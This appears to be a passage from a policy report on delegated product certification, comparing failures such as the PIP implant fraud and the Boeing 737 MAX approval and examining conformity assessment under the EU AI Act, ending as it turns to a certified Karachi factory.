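# How Delegated Certification Fails, and What It Means for AI Certifiers

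## How delegated certification works and which failures are compared

Many products can be sold only after someone, often not a government official, certifies that they meet legal safety requirements. In delegated certification, a public authority relies on a private body, or on the manufacturer's own staff, to decide whether a product complies. Private firms certify breast implants in Europe. Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In Massachusetts, the company responsible for a hazardous-waste site hires the licensed consultant who decides when the site is clean (McAllister, *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, 2012). The certifier is whoever issues the certificate, approval, rating or audit opinion.

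The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces its use of delegated certification to 1927, when fifty doctors became aviation medical examiners. The practice is now spreading to artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI systems, uses the certifiers of European product law, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes private auditors for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Other industries have used certifiers of this kind for decades, sometimes with disastrous results that inquiries and courts have documented in detail.

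### Why regulators delegate

Regulators delegate certification mostly because they are short of staff. The FAA says it lacks the resources to keep up with an expanding industry, so it leaves routine certification to "designees", private people and organisations who act in its name, and keeps its own staff for safety-critical questions and new technology. Public inspection can cover only a small share of food imports, too. According to figures McAllister cites, 9.1 million food shipments entered the United States in 2006. The Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of them, a little over one per cent, and sent 20,000 samples to a laboratory.

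Another reason to delegate is expertise. An engineer who has spent ten years on flight controls knows things about them that a visiting official does not. The Regulatory Review, an online publication on regulation, makes the same point about consumer products and adds that private certifiers often cover more of the market, because inspection strains an agency's budget. McAllister also expects companies to be more open with a verifier who has no power to punish them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after two fatal crashes, seems to weaken that last argument. The staff found that Boeing employees acting for the FAA did learn of safety problems, but in several cases raised them only inside Boeing, because no rule required them to tell the FAA.

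Speed is another argument for delegation. According to the FAA's own chronology, the official justification for each expansion of the aviation programme was that designees would serve the public faster than the agency could and reduce government spending. Brundage and colleagues make a similar case for AI. They doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to audit frontier developers, or adapt quickly enough to new kinds of model, and they would prefer that no single institution hold all the power over AI oversight. They still want the state to set minimum requirements for auditors, supervise them and punish negligent work.

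People have objected to delegation for nearly as long as it has existed. At a hearing in 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, told the same hearing that the problems his agency had seen generally came from how the programme was implemented, not from its concept. People still disagree about whether the concept is sound. McAllister agrees with the chairman and thinks delegation can work if agencies take up the job of "auditing the auditors". Three unions representing FAA staff were more doubtful. In a 2017 paper that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes, they wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to assume that a company under financial pressure will always judge its own designs correctly. Delegation has kept growing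 despite these objections. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from a US aviation trade association, reports a new FAA order that will gradually replace individual designees with delegated organisations, on the ground that organisations are more efficient to manage.

### From the law to the user

The European system shows the whole chain most clearly, and the AI Act copies it. *Standards, Certification, and Accreditation* (Galland, 2024) traces the system to a 1985 policy. The legislator passes a law stating the essential safety requirements for one sector, such as toys, lifts or medical devices. A European standards body then writes harmonised standards. These technical documents are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows them gains a legal presumption that its product complies. Next, the product undergoes conformity assessment, the procedure that shows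 whether it meets the requirements. Manufacturers do this alone for most products, but the law requires an outside check for the more sensitive ones.

The outside checkers are called notified bodies. Each member state designates organisations it considers competent and notifies the European Commission of them. A national notifying authority must monitor them, though the EU has pushed states to leave much of that work to accreditation bodies, which in effect certify the notified bodies. Once it has a certificate, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on its product and can sell it anywhere in the Union. Galland counts about 1,400 notified bodies under some 30 laws.

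The manufacturer pays the notified body that assesses it, and the notified body pays the accreditation body that oversees it. The manufacturer can choose any notified body on the list for its sector, and the bodies compete for its business. This creates a temptation for certifier shopping, which means picking the certifier that looks most lenient. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) describes how certifiers can then lower their standards to bring down their prices and make life easier for clients. Regulators promoted accreditation as the remedy, but in Galland's judgement it prevented nothing in the scandal over the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP).

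The further a party is from making the product, the less it knows about it. The manufacturer knows what went into the product and what its own tests found. The certifier knows what the manufacturer shows it and whatever else it chooses to investigate. The regulator may know little more than that a certificate exists, and the user sees only a mark. Any harm falls on users and often on people who never bought anything, such as the tenants of a building with dangerous cladding or the families living below a dam.

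Reputation is the usual explanation for why a certifier in this position would ever refuse a paying client. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, summarises the theory, which developed around financial auditors. A "gatekeeper" with many clients has built a reputation over many engagements, and it is worth more than anything the gatekeeper could earn by covering for one client. Langenbucher also collects criticisms of the theory's preconditions. Outsiders must be able to tell a bad certificate from a good one afterwards, but for many kinds of gatekeeper they can't do so reliably. No single client can be too important to the gatekeeper, but some are. A firm may even find it profitable to market itself as accommodating.

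### Three forms of delegation

The state seldom formally gives up its authority when it delegates certification. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance*, from ACUS, the federal body that advises US agencies on procedure, describes agencies as handing over technical tasks while keeping the power to regulate. How much that power matters in practice depends a good deal on how the delegation works.

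With notified bodies, the state designates a private organisation, whose certificate allows a product to be sold without an official having to examine it first. States don't have to delegate this decision. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration itself decides whether to approve the riskiest medical devices before sale, much as it does with medicines.

The US aircraft system puts the certifier inside the manufacturer. Under an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company sets up a unit of its own employees to carry out certification work for the FAA. According to FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, the law lets the agency delegate to a qualified private person any matter related to issuing a certificate, including the examination, testing and inspection behind it. The FAA created the ODA in 2005 and had it fully in place by 2009. Certifier shopping hardly arises here,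 because Boeing's unit is part of Boeing. Instead, the employee has a conflict of interest, judging a design for the public while being paid by the company that wants it to pass.

The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and stay directly involved in anything new or safety-critical. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. These counts weight trivial and vital tasks equally, so they only roughly measure how far the FAA had withdrawn. Still, a rise from about a third to nearly nine tenths is hard to reconcile with delegating only routine work.

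A credit rating agency, by contrast, publishes an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and isn't asked to certify that the bond is legal. But lawmakers wrote ratings into their rules, such as those on which bonds certain investors may hold, and this made a private opinion work much like a permit. Langenbucher notes that several laws relied on ratings in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. The EU has since put the agencies under a public supervisor and restricted rules that make institutions rely on ratings mechanically.

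### Six failures side by side

The cases below come from medicine, aviation, finance, cars, building and mining.

| Case | Product | Certifier | Payer | What got through | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP implants (2010) | Silicone breast implants | TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body | PIP, the manufacturer | An unauthorised silicone gel | Burst and leaking implants in thousands of women |
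| Boeing 737 MAX (2018–19) | Passenger aircraft | The FAA, with Boeing's own ODA unit | Boeing | Flight-control software that acted on a single sensor | 346 deaths in two crashes |
| Mortgage-bond ratings (2007) | Bonds backed by home loans | Moody's and Standard & Poor's | The banks behind the bonds | High default risk in the underlying loans | Mass downgrades and heavy investor losses |
| Volkswagen diesels (2015) | Diesel cars | US and European approval authorities, on tests that the maker ran or paid for | Volkswagen | Software that cut emissions only during the official test | Excess nitrogen oxides from about 11 million cars |
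| Grenfell Tower (2017) | Cladding panels with a plastic core | British Board of Agrément, a private certification body | Arconic, the manufacturer | Much worse fire performance in the folded panels on the tower | 72 deaths |
| Brumadinho dam (2019) | Dam holding mining waste | The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD | Vale, the mine's owner | A risk that the wet waste would suddenly turn liquid | About 270 deaths |

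Some of these cases don't fit neatly into one of the three forms. Public authorities approved the Volkswagen cars but worked largely from the company's test results. The Grenfell certificate was a private opinion that designers and building inspectors could rely on. In Brazil, the rules required an outside engineer to declare that the dam was stable, but left the mine's owner to hire the engineer.

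The harm is also much harder to determine in the bond case than in the others. HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*, a trade-press account of a US Senate inquiry, describes how the agencies downgraded the bonds in the summer of 2007 and investors then sold them in large numbers. The inquiry called the agencies a key cause of the wider crisis, while the agencies pointed to a fall in house prices that hardly anyone had expected.

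Five mechanisms appear most often in these failures. Certifiers check documents instead of products. The certified party pays for the certificate. It withholds information that would have caused its application to be rejected. Regulators supervise certifiers weakly. Certifiers are immune, or nearly immune, from legal claims by the people who relied on them. In the PIP case, for example, Galland still described TÜV Rheinland's responsibility as an open question in 2024, after trials in France and Germany and a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice.

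A sixth failure occurs when someone misjudges the hazard, either by rating a possible failure as less severe than it is or by choosing a test that measures the wrong thing. This can cause harm even if everyone is honest and diligent, because everyone who comes later applies the correct procedure to the wrong category. Boeing did not classify the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as safety-critical, so the software did not get the closer FAA scrutiny that such systems get.

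### What a list of failures cannot show

The table includes all six cases because they went wrong, so they are good evidence of how certification fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

These cases alone can't show whether being paid by clients affects a certifier's judgement. In every row, the company with something to sell or to keep running paid for at least part of the checking, but manufacturers pay notified bodies throughout the European system, including for all the lifts and pressure vessels that never hurt anyone. If every certifier depends on its clients' fees, then every certifier that fails will too, whether or not the fees affected its judgement. Testing for an effect requires comparing certifiers who differ in who pays them and in as little else as possible. It is also hard to separate the mechanisms because they occur together. At PIP, the auditors looked at the paperwork,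 the manufacturer was paying them, and the manufacturer was also hiding the gel, and nobody can rerun the case with one of the three removed.

The table leaves out successes, and there may be a great many of them. Galland criticises the European system but reports that people generally regard it as a success. In the US, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure acknowledges that airlines flew roughly 10.5 to 11 million commercial flights a year between 2010 and 2018 and had one passenger death in the whole period. Over much of that time, designees were doing more than 90 per cent of the certification work in many instances. This record suggests that delegation is not bound to fail, but it is hard to interpret. It covers only US airlines, so it excludes both 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign ones. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to it, and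 many of the aircraft in service had been approved before the ODA existed. The committee's staff thought that the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

Government-run approval can also fail, and the Boeing case includes an example. In decisions the FAA had kept for itself, its technical experts concluded that Boeing's approach to the rudder cables on the 737 MAX, and to lightning protection on the 787 airliner, was potentially unsafe and broke FAA rules. FAA managers overruled them and sided with Boeing. This account comes from one party's staff in Congress, and an agency that had relied on a single manufacturer for decades is not a pure example of government approval. But those managers were public officials whose salaries Boeing did not pay, and Boeing could not have taken its aircraft to another agency instead.

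## When manufacturers certify themselves and when a third party must

For most products with a CE mark, the manufacturer checks the product, signs a declaration and applies the mark without involving a notified body. EU law requires an outside check only for certain products, and the checks it allows vary widely in how closely anyone examines the product itself. The AI Act builds on this arrangement, so whether a third party must check AI inside a product depends largely on choices legislators made earlier for toys, lifts and medical devices.

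### The menu of procedures

The current version of the system, the New Legislative Framework, dates from 2008. The European Union's *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) is its core template. Legislators take definitions, duties and assessment procedures from it when they write a law for a particular kind of product.

In the Decision's recitals, the European Union (2008) asks legislators to word each law's essential requirements precisely enough to bind manufacturers. The wording should also let someone assess a product when no harmonised standard exists or the manufacturer prefers not to use one. Galland doubts that legislators have managed this. If a requirement is vague, the harmonised standard tends to determine in practice what counts as safe.

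Under almost any assessment procedure, the manufacturer compiles a technical file with a description of the product, a risk analysis, drawings, design calculations, test reports and a list of the standards it applied. The procedures differ in who else examines the file, the product or the factory. The Decision has eight basic procedures, called modules and lettered A to H, or sixteen counting the variants. Every product needs checks on both its design and its production, so some modules are used alone and others in pairs.

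| Route | Check on the design | Check on production |
|---|---|---|
| A | Manufacturer alone | Manufacturer alone |
| B + C | Notified body examines the "type" | Manufacturer alone |
| B + C2 | Notified body examines the type | A notified body or accredited in-house body tests random samples |
| B + D | Notified body examines the type | Notified body audits the quality system for manufacturing and final testing |
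| B + E | Notified body examines the type | Notified body audits the quality system for final testing only |
| B + F | Notified body examines the type | Notified body tests every product or a statistical sample |
| G | Notified body verifies each individual product | The same verification covers production |
| H | Notified body audits a quality system that covers design | The same audit covers production |
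| H1 | As in H, but the notified body also examines the design itself | As in H |

Module B, type examination, often includes examining a specimen of the product, but despite its name it doesn't have to. Under the Decision, the notified body may examine a complete specimen, the technical file plus specimens of critical parts, or the technical file and supporting evidence with no specimen. Under Modules D, E and H, the notified body mainly assesses the quality management system, which is the company's documented procedures for making and checking its products.

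A few of the lighter variants let the manufacturer use an accredited in-house body instead of a notified body. This is the closest European counterpart to Boeing's ODA unit, but with stricter formal separation. The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) explains that the in-house body may only do conformity assessment and must be independent of the company's design, production and commercial departments.

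All these routes lead to the same CE mark, and the Commission considers them legally equivalent though technically different. Legislators decide which routes are open for which products. In guidance quoted in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), the Commission tells legislators to pick the least onerous modules that suit the product and its hazards.

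### Gardening gloves and a safety harness

Gardening gloves and a harness for roof work both fall under the EU's law on personal protective equipment. The gloves belong to its lowest risk category, for which Jacobs and colleagues list only module A. Under this procedure, nobody outside the company has to see the gloves before they go on sale. The manufacturer works out which essential requirements apply, usually picks a harmonised standard, tests the gloves and puts the results in the technical file. It has to keep production in line with that file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and starts selling.

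The harness is in the highest category, because a fault in it can kill. Its maker must apply to a notified body for a type examination. The application contains the technical file, any specimens and a written statement that the maker has not filed the same application with another notified body. If the body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons and tell the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for the maker to get a certificate elsewhere. If it grants one, the certificate covers only the design. For production, the maker can choose between random sampling (C2) and an audited quality system (D). The maker must also report any later design change that could affect safety, and the notified body has to approve it.

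The harness maker signs the same kind of declaration as the glove maker and takes sole responsibility for it, even though a notified body has examined the design. It also adds the notified body's number to the CE mark.

Following a standard can also change which certification route a manufacturer takes. Under the 2009 directive on toy safety, a toymaker uses module A if it applies the harmonised standards, but must otherwise get a type examination. The idea is that a detailed standard leaves the manufacturer less to judge. This works only if the standard covers the real danger.

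Once products are on sale, national authorities carry out market surveillance. They can demand the declaration and the technical file, test products, and have dangerous ones withdrawn. The European Commission describes these controls as complementary to conformity assessment and equally necessary. They are a second outside check on the harness but the only one on the gloves, which people have already started wearing by then.

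### The AI Act's three routes

The AI Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by serving one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. It can also qualify by being a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law governing that product requires a third-party assessment. Article 43 sets the assessment procedure.

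In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, providers assess their own systems. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, under the internal control procedure in Annex VI. No notified body takes part, whether or not harmonised standards exist.

Before that, the company decides whether a system in a listed area counts as high-risk at all, and this decision may matter more. The system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or has no material influence on a decision. The company has to document its reasoning, register the system and show the assessment to authorities that ask for it, but it doesn't need anyone's approval beforehand.

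Biometric systems, such as face recognition at a distance or emotion recognition, are the only Annex III uses for which the Act may require a notified body. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or has applied the common specifications that the Commission can adopt as a substitute, can choose between internal control and the Annex VII procedure, which involves a notified body. A provider without such standards or specifications, or one that has applied them only in part, must use Annex VII. It can pick any notified body, but according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a public market surveillance authority takes that role for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities or for EU institutions.

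Under the procedure described on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, then continues to monitor the quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues compare this procedure to module H1, one of the most demanding conformity assessment modules.

Under these rules, outside scrutiny of a biometric system depends on the progress of standards committees. Until the standards are available, a notified body must assess the system. After that, a provider that follows them does not need the assessment. A hiring system never needs one, even though its maker may have no agreed standard to measure it against.

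AI inside regulated products takes the third route. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that procedure also covers the AI Act's requirements, so a lift manufacturer faces one assessment instead of two. The drawback, according to Jacobs and colleagues, is that most of these laws set their risk categories before anyone expected the products to contain AI. If a product did not previously need third-party assessment, AI that now controls one of its safety functions is normally not classed as high-risk.

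Jacobs and colleagues' most worrying example is custom-made medical software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, where a mistake could kill. EU device law puts such software in its highest risk class but exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment. As a result, AI in this software does not count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it. Jacobs and colleagues think legislators probably did not intend this.

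VDE, a German organisation that itself sells testing and certification, notes that a provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance are exempt. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can therefore describe some of that learning beforehand and avoid a new assessment when those changes occur.

### What changed in July 2026

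*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators' main stated reasons were delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities.

So no provider has yet been legally required to put a high-risk system through Article 43, and there is no record of how well the routes work. Even once the high-risk rules apply, they will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, and a single unit lawfully sold before then exempts later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells its hiring software in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without an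 assessment, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The amendment also settles much of an argument about products that contain AI. A product's AI counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. But some of those laws, like the toy directive, drop that requirement for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues observed that, on a literal reading, the AI in those manufacturers' toys is not high-risk. They argued that it is, because the Act sets a special condition for manufacturers who use this option, and on the literal reading that condition would never apply.

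The new wording fits their interpretation. Manufacturers of high-risk products keep any choice of procedure the product's law gives them, and an AI safety component does not by itself require them to use a notified body. But to self-assess, they must have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements, as well as the standards for the product. This is a smaller concession than it sounds, because the 2024 Act already contained the condition about standards, and nobody can meet it until suitable AI standards or specifications exist.

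In another respect, the amendment is stricter than the 2024 text, which let a product go through modules B and C without anyone auditing the company's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues considered this a serious gap. A single inspection reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so a lot depends on how the company handles unexpected behaviour later. The Commission proposed adding the audit, but its draft would also have removed the mandatory examination of the AI system's technical documentation. The final text requires both. It is unclear how this will work for a manufacturer that self-assesses, since Annex VII gives the audit to a notified body.

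Two further changes narrow the Act's reach. First, AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Second, machinery leaves the product route, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. That law is unusual in treating machine learning as a reason for outside assessment, requiring a third party wherever a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function.

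### Does an outside check make products safer?

The Commission's view that every procedure leads to the same level of conformity is a legal premise, and it would be difficult to test against accident figures. Legislators send the more dangerous products to notified bodies, so faulty harnesses will probably always kill more people than faulty gardening gloves, however good or bad the assessment. Disasters such as PIP and the 737 MAX don't help compare the procedures either, because products that can do so much damage seldom reach the market on the manufacturer's own assessment alone, so there are few self-assessed disasters to compare them with.

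A fairer test would take one kind of product, buy self-declared and independently certified examples from ordinary shops, and send them all to a laboratory with no stake in the result. The testing industry has run its own market surveys and uses them to argue for more third-party assessment, which its members sell. Before relying on the failure rates in these surveys, one would want to know how the surveyors picked the products and what they counted as a serious fault. Even a well-run survey could mislead, because a manufacturer that pays for a certificate it doesn't legally need may be a careful one that would have made a safe product anyway.

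Jacobs and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, though they write in their own names. They work for Germany's national accreditation body, which assesses certifiers and would presumably get more work from more third-party assessment. Readers can at least check their argument against the law, since it concerns the content of the procedures. But it is not evidence of how many defects a notified body would catch.

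Without better data, the choice has to rest mostly on each party's incentives and knowledge. Self-assessment is cheaper and usually faster, because the manufacturer doesn't have to pay a certifier or wait for an appointment. That matters most to small companies. The manufacturer also tends to know the product best. The European Commission wrote in 2009 that makers of new and complex products sometimes test them more competently than outside bodies can, and AI is both new and complex. The manufacturer remains responsible for the product under every module, and Jacobs and colleagues note that a CE mark is no defence against product liability.

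But the people who know the product best also want to sell it. A week before launch, they can convince themselves of an optimistic test result without anyone lying. Market surveillance then has to find the mistake, which works much better for some products than for others. Someone whose glove splits will notice and take it back to the shop. A job applicant whom a program wrongly ranks last will probably never find out. The employer may not notice either, and an authority would need data on many applicants to see a pattern. Jacobs and colleagues add that feedback from use can make a system more biased over time, while Annex VI requires only a one-time assessment of the quality management system, with no outside surveillance afterwards.

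By this reasoning, self-assessment suits products whose faults show quickly and are cheap to test for. Hiring, education and several other Annex III uses don't fit that description well, yet the Act relies on self-assessment for all of them. Sending these systems to notified bodies would help only if those bodies examined the systems themselves, rather than mainly the paperwork, as happened at PIP.

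## Audits that check documents instead of products

TÜV Rheinland audited the French implant maker PIP thirteen times between October 1996 and January 2010, according to *Situation Update on Checking Procedures Performed by the Health Authorities* (2012), a chronology by Afssaps, the French agency then responsible for medical devices. Every audit from 1997 onwards ended favourably, including the last, on 25–27 January 2010. Seven weeks later, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling most of its implants with silicone that nobody had approved for use in the body.

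TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP about once a year and stayed for up to four days. But they mainly examined PIP's system for making implants and the file describing the design, and hardly looked at the implants themselves.

### What TÜV Rheinland certified

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991, and the company made breast implants at La Seyne-sur-Mer. Under the EU's 1993 directive on medical devices, it chose a certification route much like module H. TÜV Rheinland approved its quality management system in October 1997, and from June 1999 the certificate covered implants filled with silicone gel. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class, so a notified body also had to examine the design file, as in module H1. TÜV Rheinland issued design certificates in March 2004 and May 2009. The file specified a medical-grade gel from the supplier Nusil.

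According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them. According to the same account, which came from the German courts, the auditors never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants.

### The other gel

At least 90 per cent of PIP's own gel was a silicone oil bought from industrial chemical distributors. PIP added about 8 per cent of a second oil and a small amount of a product used to protect electronic components. In a proper gel, the molecules link into a network that holds the liquid in place. Laboratories testing PIP's gel for Afssaps found little or no such linking. The gel was thickened oil and varied widely between batches. PIP itself had found that it seeped through the implant's shell more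 than Nusil's gel did.

Accounts differ on when PIP began using the unapproved silicone gel. Mas, PIP's founder, told inspectors that he had "always used" it in the smooth and textured implants. The criminal investigation dated the fraud from October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

PIP hid its substitute gel physically and on paper. *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (Rosnoblet and Thomas, 2018) reports from the police investigation that employees removed the evidence before TÜV Rheinland's annual inspections. The production records listed Nusil's gel regardless of what was in the implant. PIP had no written procedure for making the substitute, and an employee later had to describe to Afssaps by email how he used to mix it. An auditor who started with the company's list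 of procedures would therefore have found no sign of the substitute.

### What the invoices and the implants would have shown

PIP could hide containers for a few days, but it was harder to hide how little Nusil gel it bought. Purchases fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought none, though it made about 20,000 silicone implants that year. If each held 300 grams, they would have needed six tonnes of gel.

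The French courts concluded that TÜV Rheinland's auditors should have noticed the mismatch when they were at the factory on 24–26 November 2004. In the French account, unlike the German one, the auditors checked the purchasing department, and several of them told investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. They apparently looked at how PIP bought materials but did not compare the quantities with its output.

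TÜV Rheinland replied that the comparison is harder than it sounds. PIP bought many materials, including other silicones from Nusil, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to isolate the right gel and the right implants, then allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV Rheinland argued that this made sense only if the auditor already had a reason for suspicion. This is a fair objection to reconciling every ingredient at every visit. It is less convincing when the ingredient is the filling, which makes up most of a silicone implant, and the records show no purchases of it for a year. The Cour de cassation called the discrepancy an obvious anomaly, and the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) found that faulty surveillance of PIP's quality system had helped keep the implants on the market.

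Checking PIP's purchases in 2004 could have ended the fraud more than five years earlier, though it would not have prevented it. PIP might have responded by forging invoices, but an auditor can check those with the supplier. PIP could also have bought the real gel and thrown it away, but then it would have saved no money.

Analysing an implant would have given more direct evidence, provided that the auditor chose one filled with PIP's own gel. Afssaps' laboratory could tell that gel from Nusil's by measuring the size of the molecules. But from 2006 PIP filled some ranges with genuine Nusil gel, so an implant from one of those would have passed. The laboratory also had to analyse the gel itself, because the standard mechanical tests gave mixed results. PIP's textured implants failed on how far the shell stretched before breaking but passed on resistance to fatigue.

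Letting the company choose the samples defeats much of the purpose of testing products. In June 2001 Afssaps asked PIP to send five implants, and its tests found only Nusil gel. The fraud had not yet begun if the criminal investigation has the date right, but if Mas was telling the truth, it was already under way and PIP had sent the agency five good implants.

### How the fraud came out

Doctors in France were supposed to report ruptured implants, but many didn't. By their reports, about 0.11 per cent of the PIP silicone implants sold had ruptured by the end of 2009, which was within the range for other makers. PIP's own reports would have raised the figure to 0.61 per cent, but Afssaps excluded them because it assumed that PIP was reporting more thoroughly than its competitors.

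Individual warnings were more useful. A surgeon in Marseille wrote to Afssaps in November 2008 about implants failing in his patients, wrote again in October 2009, and got an answer in March 2010. On 26 November 2009 one of the agency's outside experts passed on photographs of raw-material containers that had not come from Nusil. One label carried PIP's name and town. Afssaps questioned PIP, which named only Nusil as its gel supplier, and in February 2010 the agency noticed that some of PIP's answers didn't match.

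Even then, the agency's inspection unit did not suspect fraud and gave PIP five days' notice. The inspector received a photograph of the containers the day before the visit. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the inspectors came across six discarded plastic containers of Silopren, an industrial silicone, at the factory. They established the fraud on 17 March, the second day of the visit. Afssaps suspended sales on 29 March, and PIP went into liquidation the next day.

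TÜV Rheinland had also announced its January audit, so advance notice can't fully explain why it found nothing. The French inspectors came because implants were bursting, and they had a photograph of what to look for.

By then PIP had sold silicone implants in 71 countries. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès* gives a total of nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010. About 30,000 French women received them, and more than 18,000 have had them removed. Medical Xpress' *German firm on trial over faulty French breast implants* (2013) puts the number of women who received them worldwide at more than 400,000.

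It is much less clear how many of them suffered physical harm. Surgeons who answered an Afssaps survey reported rupture rates from zero to 10 per cent, and a study at Rouen University Hospital found 23 ruptures among 192 implants. All the PIP gels that laboratories tested on rabbits' skin caused irritation. France's cancer institute found no higher risk of cancer than with other brands. In December 2011 the government nevertheless advised surgeons to offer removal even to women without symptoms. Afssaps described this as a precaution, taken because the gel was an irritant and not the approved one, the implants had quality defects, and batches varied.

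### What a quality-system audit can detect

The 1993 directive required manufacturers to have a quality system that "must ensure that the products conform", and to document every part of it. The notified body audited this system and then checked periodically that the manufacturer kept to it. Such an audit shows that the products are good only if the design is safe, the written procedures produce that design, the workers follow the procedures, and the records describe what the workers did.

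There are good reasons to audit this way. A laboratory has to cut an implant open to analyse its gel, and finding one good implant reveals little about the next thousand if the process is erratic. A well-run process protects the quality of every implant. Auditing the process can also reveal problems, such as an uncalibrated instrument, before they produce a faulty implant.

The auditors read the procedures, design data, test results, calibration records and staff qualifications, and walk through the factory. In its French appeal, TÜV Rheinland described reviewing documents, questioning employees and following randomly chosen batches to see whether PIP had ordered, received, checked and stored materials as its system required. But following a batch mostly means comparing one of the manufacturer's documents with another. Auditors don't normally open the product or ask the supplier what it delivered.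 The directive allowed TÜV Rheinland to make surprise visits and have products tested, but the EU court held that it had no general duty to do so without evidence of a problem.

Harkin (2024), in *A qualitative study exploring policy-amenable factors influencing medical device-related patient safety*, says that notified bodies do not approve devices, but only verify that the documentation and quality system are adequate. This is a little too strong for the highest risk class, where they also certify the design. But even then, they base the design certificate on a file that the manufacturer supplies. Many audits of AI systems also rely on files supplied by the developer.

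PIP's own history includes most of the faults that such an audit may meet.

| Fault | Example at PIP | Can an audit of the records find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers depart from the procedure and record it honestly | One batch of gel mixed at 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1 | Yes, if the auditor happens to pick that batch |
| A necessary check is missing | No limits on how far the mixture could vary | Yes |
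| Workers follow an unsuitable procedure | Washing implants in a disinfectant not meant for them | Only if the auditor questions the procedure itself |
| False records contradict other records | Thousands of implants, but no gel purchases | Yes, if the auditor compares quantities |
| False records agree with each other | Production records naming Nusil's gel | No. It takes a product test, a physical search or an informant |

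French inspectors found the first two faults in June 2001 by reading a sample of production records. PIP blamed a weighing error for the irregular batch, withdrew it and promised better controls, and the inspectors declared all the problems resolved.

PIP's use of a disinfectant shows how a bad procedure can pass an audit without anyone lying. From December 1996 PIP washed its implants in a product containing glutaraldehyde, a toxic chemical. It described this step in 1997 to TÜV Rheinland, which did not treat it as a potential risk. In August 2001 the disinfectant's manufacturer told Afssaps that it did not recommend the product for breast implants, and a laboratory found traces of glutaraldehyde on them. Afssaps first demanded that PIP stop using the disinfectant and recall the implants. Ten days later it dropped its plan to suspend sales, because the wash matched the description in the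 certification file. PIP switched to hydrogen peroxide anyway. It is unclear whether the residue harmed anyone. The public agency, like the private auditor, had accepted the process because it followed the approved documents.

### A certified factory in Karachi

On 20 August 2012, RINA, a certification company based in Genoa, certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi to SA8000, a voluntary standard on working conditions. On 11 September, a fire there killed more than 250 workers. No government had delegated this decision to RINA, but the method was similar to that used in delegated certification. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, describes SA8000 as a certificate that companies receive after an audit of their policies, procedures and documentation.

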